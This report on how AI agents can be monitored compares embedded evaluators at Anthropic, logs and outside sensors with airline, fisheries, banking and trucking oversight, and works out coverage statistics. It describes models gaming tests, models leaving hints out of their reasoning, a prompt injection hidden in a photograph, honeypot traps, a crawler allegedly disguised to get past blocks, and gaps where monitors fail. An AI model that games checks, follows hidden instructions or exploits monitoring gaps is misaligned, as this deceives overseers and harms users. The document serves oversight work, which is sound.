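Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin developed the LOSA method with airlines in the 1990s. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) lists ten characteristics that define the method, because many people were still unclear about what it was. Most of these characteristics concern trust. In the version on the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* page, observers are peers of the people they watch, participation is voluntary, and management and the union sponsor the project together.

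To protect confidentiality, the US Air Force Safety Center, which offers LOSA to its own units, tells observers to record no names, flight numbers or other identifying details. Crews may refuse an observer. Observers don't debrief or interview crews after the flight, so they lose much of the chance to ask questions that makes a person useful elsewhere. The LOSA Collaborative, the company James Klinect founded to run these audits, adds in *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* that management and front-line workers sign a confidentiality agreement before each audit, and that a trusted site must hold the data. It argues that workers who feel comfortable about data security are more likely to behave naturally. That is plausible, but the company sells the service, and its argument doesn't replace a measurement of the effect.

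By 2018 the company had helped more than 80 operators with nearly 150 projects and 25,000 observations, according to the trade publication AIN (2018). That averages about 170 observations per project, enough for an airline to see which errors are common on its flights, which it cannot learn from accident investigations and voluntary reports.

The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) states that an airline needs no FAA approval for a LOSA and has no duty to share the results, so the regulator may never learn of a widespread problem that the airline finds. The promise also makes LOSA a poor way to deal with one dangerous pilot, and the pilots who refuse an observer may be the ones who fly worst.

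| Observer | Powers | What staff risk by being open | Who learns the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries observer | None, but officials can act on her notes | A fine or lost fishing time | The observer programme and fisheries managers |
| Resident bank examiner | Full access; the agency can issue orders and fines | Penalties for the bank, sometimes for individuals | The agency and the bank |
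| LOSA observer | None | Very little, if everyone keeps the agreement | The airline, and the regulator if the airline agrees |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | None in law; access by agreement | Embarrassment for the company, possibly trouble with an employer | Anthropic and, with redactions, the public |

The more an observer's findings can hurt people, the more reason they have to hide things from her. A monitoring programme can partly avoid this problem by assigning observation and enforcement to different people. For example, an airline can run a LOSA while government inspectors enforce the rules on other flights, as long as pilots believe that the observers and inspectors do not share information.

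### Six people and 30,000 agents

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

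Much of what these embedded evaluators might want to observe happens too fast for anyone to watch. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures Anthropic published about its own use of AI in August. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. This figure excludes agents on its other platforms and all customer use of its models. An automated monitor checked each agent action before it took effect, and examined more than a billion decisions during the month, an average of over 370 a second.

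The table divides those volumes among six people who each spend 40 hours a week on nothing else. It gives only a rough idea of the workload because the August figures predate the announcement of METR's access.

| What Anthropic reported | Share per person | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents running at once | 5,000 agents | None, if all need watching together |
| Over 1 billion decisions in August | 167 million a month | Less than 0.004 seconds |
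| About 21,000 blocked decisions in August (1 in 47,000) | 3,500 a month | Just under 3 minutes |
| About 100,000 transcripts flagged each week for further automated review | 16,700 a week | About 9 seconds |
| About 50 cases passed to humans each week | 8 a week | Almost 5 hours |

Hiring more observers would not close this gap. An organisation would need about 1,650 full-time staff to read a billion decisions in a month at one per second, and most decisions take longer than a second to understand. The six observers could comfortably read the 50 cases that Anthropic's system passes to humans, but they would see only the cases that system had chosen and would learn little about the faults it misses.

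Anthropic's own employees also have difficulty keeping track of what their agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. By August, agents that work interactively with employees were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees responded by building tools to show them what their agents were doing. An observer who joins such a company therefore cannot rely on asking colleagues what the agents did, because they may not know.

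### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in October 2026. Large banks, he said, have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice behind them. Six evaluators with the same access as employees also receive as many documents, and he expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up while important things go unread. He said he had seen two auditors in security audits of large organisations find real problems in the areas they had time to reach and learn little about the rest. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

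Others in the industry were more positive. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called it "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped that other AI companies would do the same. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared it to letting a reviewer see how someone arrived at the answers as well as the finished homework. All three men work for firms that sell security services, and none said he had seen the evaluators' work.

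The best reply to Krell is that the evaluators' job is to examine decisions, safeguards and records, which takes far fewer people than watching each action. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Bank examiners work in a similar way. Rather than watch every payment, they ask who may approve a large one, test whether the control works, and look at what happened the last time it failed. An evaluator at Anthropic could ask who sets the threshold at which the automated monitor blocks an agent, whether anyone has lowered it to speed up work, and what happened to the 50 most serious cases from each week of the previous month. METR staff have previously argued that companies' reluctance to grant access limits outside evaluation more than METR's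 own capacity does, and that placing an employee inside a company to observe takes less labour than a full evaluation.

METR's other work at Anthropic shows what a small group can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

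The same project led METR to question one of Anthropic's judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then, a view it could reach without watching 30,000 agents. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators. It is therefore evidence of what small teams can achieve, but not yet of what these six evaluators have done.

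Observers have also helped by asking questions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it followed up the company's written answers with further questions and interviews. One of these exchanges helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about a training method. The method might have made it harder to monitor a model reliably by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A log of the model's actions would not have revealed this miscommunication.

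Krell is still right about rare events. If the six evaluators randomly sampled 300 of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's system flags in a week, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which the team could manage. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained something serious, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the team found nothing serious, it could not rule out several hundred serious cases among the rest, and it would learn nothing about transcripts that the system never flagged. A small team can test whether a safeguard works as the company describes, but it cannot promise that no agent did anything dangerous.

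AI can help evaluators read more. METR used free access to Anthropic's models for its research assessment, mostly to analyse data. An evaluator who uses the company's own model to search its records needs another way to check that the model finds what is there, such as reading part of the material herself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

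An evaluator in an office is safer than an observer at sea, but she also depends on her hosts for her computer, her access and, above all, what employees choose to tell her. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is weaker than a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) agreement, which workers' representatives sign as well as management, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees elsewhere cautious about talking to evaluators. Confidentiality is also harder to keep in an AI company. One airline crew is hard to identify among hundreds of flights, but only three or four people may have worked on a safeguard that failed, and their colleagues could identify them even if the published report named nobody.

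## Electronic logs, cameras and outside sensors

Six people cannot watch 30,000 agents at work, so a monitor has to rely mostly on records to learn about an AI system. Some records are logs the system makes of its own inputs, outputs and actions. Others come from sensors, which measure activity without relying on those logs. A log usually contains much more detail, but a sensor can reveal activity missing from the log.

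### The log of one refund

In the example of the customer whose $60 coat arrived torn, suppose the retailer's refund agent now sends photographs to a second AI agent, run by an outside firm, and a member of staff must approve any refund above $50. A full log of the session might look like this invented example.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Session 48213; the refund agent, acting for the retailer; the customer's account number |
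| Model version | The model's name, exact version and settings |
| Instructions | Version 31 of the retailer's instructions and that day's returns policy, both in full |
| Input, 14:02:07 | The customer's message and photograph |
| Tool call, 14:02:09 | A request to the order database; reply: one coat, $60, delivered nine days ago |
| Call to another agent, 14:02:11 | The photo-checking agent's name, owner and model version; the question it received; reply: tear visible on left shoulder |
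| Written reasoning, 14:02:15 | The refund agent's working before it proposed a refund |
| Approval, 14:06:40 | Staff member 212 approved $60 after seeing the agent's summary but not the photograph |
| Tool call, 14:06:41 | A request to the payment service; reply: accepted, with a payment reference |
| Output, 14:06:43 | A message telling the customer to expect the money within five days |

The log needs separate entries for the payment and the message because the agent might tell a customer that her money is on its way when the payment has failed. The version numbers help a reviewer find the cause of a problem. If wrongful refusals doubled on a Tuesday, the retailer may have changed its instructions that morning, or the outside firm may have updated its photo-checking agent without telling anyone.

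Logs are most likely to lack the approval entry. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system over who should check what. In the example, a log that recorded only "approved by staff" would suggest somebody had looked at the coat.

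The retailer, the cloud host and the developer would also need to use the same number for each session. Otherwise a monitor with records from all three could not reliably match them.

The retailer can afford to store all of this. If each of its million monthly sessions included a 3-megabyte photograph, six months of photographs would take up about 18 terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Privacy is the greater obstacle, because the files contain customers' names, addresses and sometimes faces.

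### Keeping only the metadata

One way to protect privacy is to keep only metadata, which describes a session without recording its content. For the refund, this would include the times, version numbers, tool names, amount paid and any error codes. Metadata can show that refusals rose on Tuesday, that the payment service failed for an hour, or that staff approve most refunds within four seconds, too quickly to be reading them.

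Metadata doesn't show whether a decision was right. Suppose one customer sends a photograph of a torn coat, and another sends a photograph of an undamaged coat with faint text in one corner that instructs the agent to approve the claim. If the agent follows that instruction and pays both customers, each session contains one message, one photograph, one order lookup and one payment of $60, and their metadata could be identical.

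The retailer could also keep a digital fingerprint of each photograph, a short code that software computes from the file. If the customer later produced her photograph, a reviewer could confirm that the agent had received the same file. But nobody can rebuild a photograph from its fingerprint, so this helps only if someone else has kept the original.

Even a log meant to hold the content may hold only part of it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of about 8 megabytes. Each fingerprint matched what the software had read, so checking it would not have exposed the problem. An agent's log can have the same problem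 if it cuts off long documents, which matters particularly if a hidden instruction comes near the end. The log should therefore mark every entry it cuts short.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can help a reviewer understand its decision. If the refund agent wrote that the photograph was too dark and that the policy told it to refuse doubtful claims, the retailer would know which sentence of the policy to rewrite. The refusal alone would not show this.

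A model's reasoning can also expose misconduct that is hard to recognise from its actions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of cases when it could read the first model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions.

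But models don't always write down what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These results may understate how useful written reasoning is, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing much down. In a long task that requires written working, the model can leave out less.

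The two results are compatible. Reasoning that mentions cheating is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence that all is well. Reviewers should compare the reasoning with the tool calls, which show what the agent did. They may not have the full reasoning, because some developers give customers only a summary.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring (such as one that ranks job applicants), education and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. The refund agent almost certainly falls outside this category.

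Three articles of the Act cover logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider (usually the company that developed the system) and the deployer. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

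Both retention duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If a cloud host holds a hiring system's log and is neither the system's provider nor its deployer, these articles do not require the host to keep the log. The provider and the deployer could then each correctly say that the log was not under their control.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

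- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028.

The Act also generally exempts systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

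The Act mostly leaves open what a log must contain. Article 12 sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the list covers only input that led to a match, a system could comply without keeping any image of a wanted person it failed to recognise.

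For every other high-risk system, the article states the log's purposes and lets the provider choose what to record. It doesn't mention instructions, tool calls, written reasoning or the identity of other agents. Suppose a hiring system logged only the time, the model version and each applicant's score. Its provider could see average scores drifting, and might argue this was enough for monitoring. But a rejected applicant couldn't tell from the log whether the system had misread her CV.

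A provider that builds a hiring system on someone else's model may also struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) report this in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, for which they worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to apply the Act to hiring systems. The provider can log what it sends to the model and what comes back, but it may not know that the developer has changed something in between.

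Access to the logs is also limited. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give regulators access on request. The Act's three logging articles give independent monitors no right to see them.

### The draft logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development in July.

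VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the earlier draft, which has three triggers for recording: routine operation, automated performance or safety checks, and human intervention. The log must describe errors in detail, including how serious each one was, whether the system tried again, and whether it told the user. The draft also calls for times, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. It sets no fixed format, so a monitor watching refund agents at 20 retailers might have to interpret 20 differently organised logs.

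CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard from May 2026, builds on the international standard and connects it to the AI Act. It goes further than Article 12 in two ways. First, it counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. For the refund agent, this could include a payment that the customer never receives, which an ordinary log of actions would miss. Second, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the company to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take much longer than six months.

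The European draft is due for publication at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin. A company that follows the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. If the work is delayed by more than a few months, companies will have to design their logs from the text of Article 12 alone.

### Cameras and gear sensors on fishing boats

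Fisheries have long had to decide when to record. Since 2015, a US programme has required cameras on boats that catch tuna and swordfish in the Atlantic with longlines, which stretch for tens of kilometres and carry hundreds of baited hooks. The cameras let officials check how many bluefin tuna, a species under strict catch limits, the crews report.

The equipment works as follows:

1. One sensor measures pressure in the hydraulic system that powers the fishing gear. Another detects when the drum that winds in the line is turning.
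2. When these sensors indicate that the crew is hauling in the line, a control box switches on the cameras. One camera films the deck, and another films the water beside the rail, where the crew may release a fish without bringing it aboard.
3. A satellite positioning receiver adds the time and place.
4. The recordings go ashore, where reviewers watch a sample and compare it with the captain's reports.

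The system combines readings from two gear sensors, one for pressure and one for drum rotation. High pressure alone might mean that the crew is using a crane, but high pressure while the drum is turning almost certainly means that a line is coming in. The system can therefore infer fishing even if the captain reports no haul.

Reviewers identify each fish from video by its shape and colour and, in some programmes, estimate its length against a marked board. A formula then converts length into weight. Because weight rises roughly with the cube of length, overestimating a fish's length by 10% overestimates its weight by about 33%. Species that look alike are hard to tell apart on video, and cameras cannot take the tissue samples that a human observer would collect.

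A trigger also determines what the system doesn't record. If the crew keeps a forbidden fish on deck during the haul and throws it overboard an hour later, the cameras may already be off. Some programmes prevent this by keeping cameras running for the whole trip, which produces many more hours of video. Crews can also work outside the camera's view, and spray or fish slime can cover the lens if nobody cleans it.

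An AI log can have the same weakness. Suppose the retailer's software started recording only when the refund agent contacted the payment service. The log would fully record every refund but omit the honest claims that the agent refused. A monitor who wanted to count wrongful refusals would need recording to start with the customer's first message.

Vessel cameras are sensors because they do not rely on the captain's logbook, but they are not fully independent of the boat, since the crew supplies their power and cleans their lenses. Similarly, a monitoring tool that runs on an AI company's servers can record more than the agent's own log, but the company may still be able to switch it off.

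### Electronic logging devices in lorries

Most American lorry drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after 10 hours off. Drivers used to record their working hours on paper, which made it easy to hide an illegally long day. Since December 2017, US rules have required most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the lorry's engine.

The device starts recording driving time once the lorry reaches a set speed of no more than 5 miles per hour. While the lorry is moving, it makes an entry at least every hour with the time, place, distance driven and hours the engine has run. It also makes an entry when someone starts or stops the engine, when a driver logs in or out, and when the driver's status changes. After the lorry has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to confirm that they are still on a driving shift. If nobody responds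 within a minute, it changes the status to "on duty, not driving".

The device records driving when the wheels turn, which is hard to fake. For the rest of the day, the driver chooses between "off duty", "sleeper berth" and "on duty, not driving". A driver who spends three hours unloading the lorry can record that time as rest. The device cannot detect that he was working, or whether he slept while in his berth.

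The device also cannot identify who is driving. It records whose account is logged in, so a driver who has used up his hours might continue under a colleague's name. If nobody logs in, it assigns the driving time to an unidentified driver, and the haulage company must account for it. Drivers and companies can correct other mistakes, but they must explain the change, and the device keeps the original entry. Nobody can change automatically recorded driving into rest. The company must keep the records for six months. These rules address false records of driving, not whether the devices have made roads safer.

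The division between automatic and manual entries would suit an AI log. Software can record that the refund agent contacted the payment service, just as the lorry's device records that the wheels turned. The purpose of the payment, the reason for an approval and the care a member of staff took are more like the driver's choice between work and rest, which a person has to enter. A reviewer should know which entries the software recorded and which relied on a person's account.

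If several agents share one account at a payment service, the log will show that the account issued a refund but not which agent did it. Each agent needs its own credentials, and when one agent gives another a task, the log should identify both agents.

### Detecting ships that do not broadcast

Cameras and logging devices monitor only the vessels and lorries that carry them, so finding the others requires an outside sensor. Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. But a captain can switch the transmitter off, and many fishing boats don't have to carry one.

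*Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) found these ships by comparing AIS broadcasts with satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Radar satellites send out pulses and measure the reflections, so they work at night and through cloud. A metal hull reflects strongly and appears as a bright spot on the sea. Software located the bright spots, estimated each vessel's length, and checked for an AIS broadcast from the same place and time. A separate model used the vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth, to estimate whether it was a fishing boat.

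The team found no matching public broadcast for 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa, so maps based only on AIS had made these waters look much emptier than they were.

These figures don't measure illegal fishing, because a boat without AIS may be following its country's rules, and its government may track it through a private system. The satellites also miss most small boats, take only occasional snapshots, and cannot show a ship's name or what it has caught. They show where inspectors might look, but an inspector still has to find out what the boat was doing.

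### Records that websites and services keep

AI agents leave traces on systems that their developers do not control. When the refund agent pays a customer, the payment company keeps its own record. When an agent visits a website, the site's server can record the time, the page requested and the internet address the request came from. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, their requests reached Hugging Face's servers regardless of what OpenAI's own logs contained.

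Companies already keep these records for billing, security and repairs. Monitors can use them to make the same comparison that Paolo and colleagues made at sea. Suppose the refund agent's log lists 41,200 refunds in a month, but the payment company's records show 41,260 from the agent's account. The 60 extra payments would mean that the log is incomplete or that somebody else used the account. A monitor could find this out without reading any customer messages.

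The comparison only works for actions that reach another company. The payment company receives nothing when a refund is refused, so its records cannot be used to find wrongful refusals. The retailer's customers are the better source for those.

Website operators often cannot tell which visitors are AI agents. A visiting program normally identifies itself in a line of text, which it can falsify. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler in this way. Cloudflare had created new websites that were not listed in search engines, with instructions barring automated visitors. It then asked Perplexity's service about those sites and received details of their contents. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked the crawler that identified itself as Perplexity's, further requests came from a program imitating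 an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another service's.

Some agents now identify themselves more reliably. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, cryptographically signs its requests, and a website can check the signature against a published key. Like AIS, this helps to identify operators who want to be identified, but an agent built for fraud will not sign its requests.

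*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes servers set up to detect undeclared AI agents. The servers looked easy to break into, and the text shown to intruders contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary hacking program would ignore. Reply speed then helped to separate models from people, who take longer to read and type. In about three months, the servers recorded more than 8 million attempted attacks, eight of which looked like the work of AI agents.

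That small number is weak evidence of how common such agents are in 2026. It also excludes any agent that recognised the trap, ignored the hidden text or attacked other servers. Still, the method shows that an outsider can detect some AI activity without any AI company's cooperation.

### Measuring power and network traffic in data centres

Monitors can also measure AI activity at data centres, without relying on the AI system's own logs. Data centre operators already meter electricity and network traffic to run the buildings and bill customers. Epoch AI, an outside research group, uses public documents such as permits, along with satellite pictures of cooling equipment, to estimate how much power large data centres can use. These estimates can show that a company has built a large site, but not what its chips are computing.

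Several researchers have proposed giving an independent monitor its own instruments inside the building, mainly to enforce future international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues discuss separate monitoring devices that would attach to AI chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but warn that much of the technology still needs to be built or tested. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, for inspectors to check later. These are designs for a future programme, and a monitor could not order the equipment today.

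A power sensor would measure how much electricity the chips draw from moment to moment. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas demand from the public rises and falls over the day, so the sensor could expose a large training run that a company had not declared. It would be much less useful for finding a small group of misbehaving agents. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, and ordinary changes in demand would hide it.

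A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. In one proposed use, the company would declare which model it was running, and the tap would keep a protected record of the model's inputs and outputs. The monitor would later pick a few of those inputs at random and run them through the declared model on a computer that both sides trusted. If the outputs matched the record, the company had probably been running the model it named; if not, it might have used another model or changed the instructions.

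This check must allow for small mismatches, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, but still detect a substituted model. If the traffic is encrypted, a simple tap may reveal only its amount and timing. A monitor that can decrypt the traffic gains access to customers' conversations and possibly the company's trade secrets, so the designs keep the data inside the building and release only the result of the check.

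Even a perfect match could show only that the refund agent used the declared model and instructions when it refused a claim, not that the refusal was fair.

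## Coverage and its gaps

A monitor can learn from logs and sensors only about the activity they record. Coverage is the share of activity relevant to the monitor's purpose that the monitor observes or records. A coverage gap is relevant activity that no observer, log or sensor captures.

A coverage figure means little unless the monitor states what total it is a fraction of. Suppose a developer sells its refund agent to 20 retailers, which together handle 5 million sessions a month. Eighteen retailers give an independent monitor their logs, which omit four in ten of the agent's actions, such as its calls to other agents. The two largest retailers, which handle 3 million of the sessions, refuse to share their logs. They also have the strictest returns policies and account for 90% of all wrongly refused refunds.

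| Coverage as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 18 of 20 retailers | 90% |
| Sessions | 2 million of 5 million | 40% |
| Actions | 60% of the actions in 40% of the sessions | 24% |
| Harm | Wrongful refusals at the 18 retailers | 10% |

A monitor could cover 90% of deployments and still miss 90% of wrongful refusals, if those refusals happened in the other 10% of deployments. The share of harm covered matters most but is the hardest to calculate, because nobody can count harm that went unnoticed. Most programmes therefore report coverage of something easier to count, such as sessions or, in fisheries monitoring, trips.

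### Two tuna fleets in the western Pacific

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), an international body that manages tuna fishing, sets different coverage rules for two kinds of boat. Purse seiners, which close a net around a whole school of fish, must carry an observer on every trip in the tropical waters between 20°N and 20°S. The Commission suspended this rule during the COVID-19 pandemic and restored it on 1 January 2023, according to WCPFC (2025). For longliners, the minimum observer coverage has been 5% of fishing activity since 2012.

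In *Status of Observer Data Management*, Panizza, Vidal and colleagues (2026) compare these rules with the data that arrive. They work for the Pacific Community, which processes observers' records for the Commission. For purse seiners, they used satellite tracking to estimate the number of trips in 2025, then counted how many had reached each later stage by July 2026.

| Stage | Trips | Share of estimated trips |
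|---|---|---|
| Estimated from tracking | 2,217 | 100% |
| Observer's presence confirmed | 1,880 | 85% |
| Observer's data received | 1,809 | 82% |
| Data entered in the database | 939 | 42% |

Actual observer coverage may be higher than 85%, because some of the estimated trips may have involved no fishing and some national programmes don't send lists of where they placed observers. The 42% will also rise as staff work through the backlog, as they had entered 94% of the data received for 2023. But a scientist who needed the 2025 data in July 2026 could use data from fewer than half the trips, even though observers had been on most of them.

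Observer data covered 6.7% of all hooks set by longliners in 2024 and, on the data received so far, 4.1% in 2025. Each country chooses whether to measure its own fleet's coverage in trips, days at sea, days fished or hooks, and this choice can change the result a great deal. For example, if a fleet makes 90 trips of 10 days and 10 trips of 100 days, observers who join 10 of the short trips cover 10% of the trips but only about 5% of the days.

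The coverage a country reports can also differ from what Panizza and colleagues calculate from the data it submits. For 2024, Vanuatu reported observers on 6 of 48 longline trips, or 12.5%, but its submitted data showed observers on 5 of 118 trips, or 4.2%. The lower figure, which is mostly due to the larger total number of trips, is below the 5% minimum. China reported 10.3% coverage for 2025, but the data it had submitted showed only 3.1%. Both calculations for China used the same total number of fishing days but different numbers of observed days. Late submissions could narrow this gap.

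The conservation group WWF called 5% coverage "statistically and practically useless" in December 2025 (Ligaiula, 2025). It wants human observers or cameras to cover all longline fishing. The Commission itself lists the difference in coverage between the two fleets as one of its monitoring gaps (Ligaiula, 2025). It adopted standards for electronic monitoring in 2024, but their implementation did not advance in 2025, according to ISSF (2025), a foundation that promotes sustainable tuna fishing. ISSF thinks even an interim target of 20% would need much faster progress.

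Whether 5% coverage is useless depends on what the Commission wants to find out, because detecting a rare event, estimating how often it happens, and showing that it hardly ever happens require different amounts of coverage.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose the refund agent reveals a customer's address in ten sessions in a month, and a monitor reads a random share p of all sessions. The monitor misses any one of these failures with probability 1 − p. If the failures occur independently, it misses all ten with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself ten times. For k failures, the chance of seeing at least one is therefore:

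1 − (1 − p)^k

The monitor has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten failures at 5% coverage and an 89% chance at 20% coverage.

| Failures in the month | 1% coverage | 5% coverage | 20% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a failure happens only once, the chance of seeing it equals the coverage, so a monitor that wants to be 95% sure of seeing it must watch 95% of all activity. This makes very rare events expensive to monitor. *ObsCovgTools* (Curtis and Carretta, 2020) describes software that does such calculations for fisheries. Curtis and Carretta applied it to boats that catch swordfish and sharks off California with drifting nets, and Oceana, a conservation group, cites their results in a letter opposing permission for the fishery to catch protected animals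 accidentally. For a 95% chance of seeing any accidental catch of loggerhead turtles that occurred within a year, observers would need to cover 95% of the fishing. For short-beaked common dolphins, which the nets catch more often, they would need to cover only 21%.

Watching for longer helps if a failure keeps happening. If a system fails ten times a month, a monitor with 5% coverage has a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first month and a 95% chance over six months. Extending observation to five years lowers the coverage needed for the common dolphins from 21% to 4%, but for the turtles only from 95% to 92%, because even five years may contain just one catch. An AI monitor may not have six months, because if the developer updates the model every few weeks, the monitor has to start counting again each time.

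Seeing a failure also doesn't show how common it is. A monitor with 20% coverage would estimate the total number of failures by multiplying the number it saw by five. If there were ten failures, it would have a 30% chance of seeing two and correctly estimating ten, a 27% chance of seeing one and estimating five, and a 20% chance of seeing three and estimating fifteen.

In 2025, observers on longline boats recorded 41 cases of crews misreporting discards of the species they were fishing for. WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme (ROP)* (2026) multiplies this by 20 to estimate 820 cases across the fleet, assuming that coverage is about 5% and that activity is fairly uniform. It also estimates 20 cases of another type of violation from a single observed case. If observers had watched a random 5% of the fishing, one observed case would be consistent with any total from 1 to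 about 110. The estimate of 820 is much less sensitive to chance, but it still depends on the observed boats being typical of the fleet.

### When the sample contains no failures

A monitor that finds no failures can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose it reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, such a sample would contain no failures about 5% of the time, and less often if the rate were higher. The monitor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for any large sample of n sessions the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

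The retailer handles a million sessions a month, so that limit still allows 300 failures a month. That may be acceptable if each failure is a late reply, but probably not if the agent reveals a customer's address each time.

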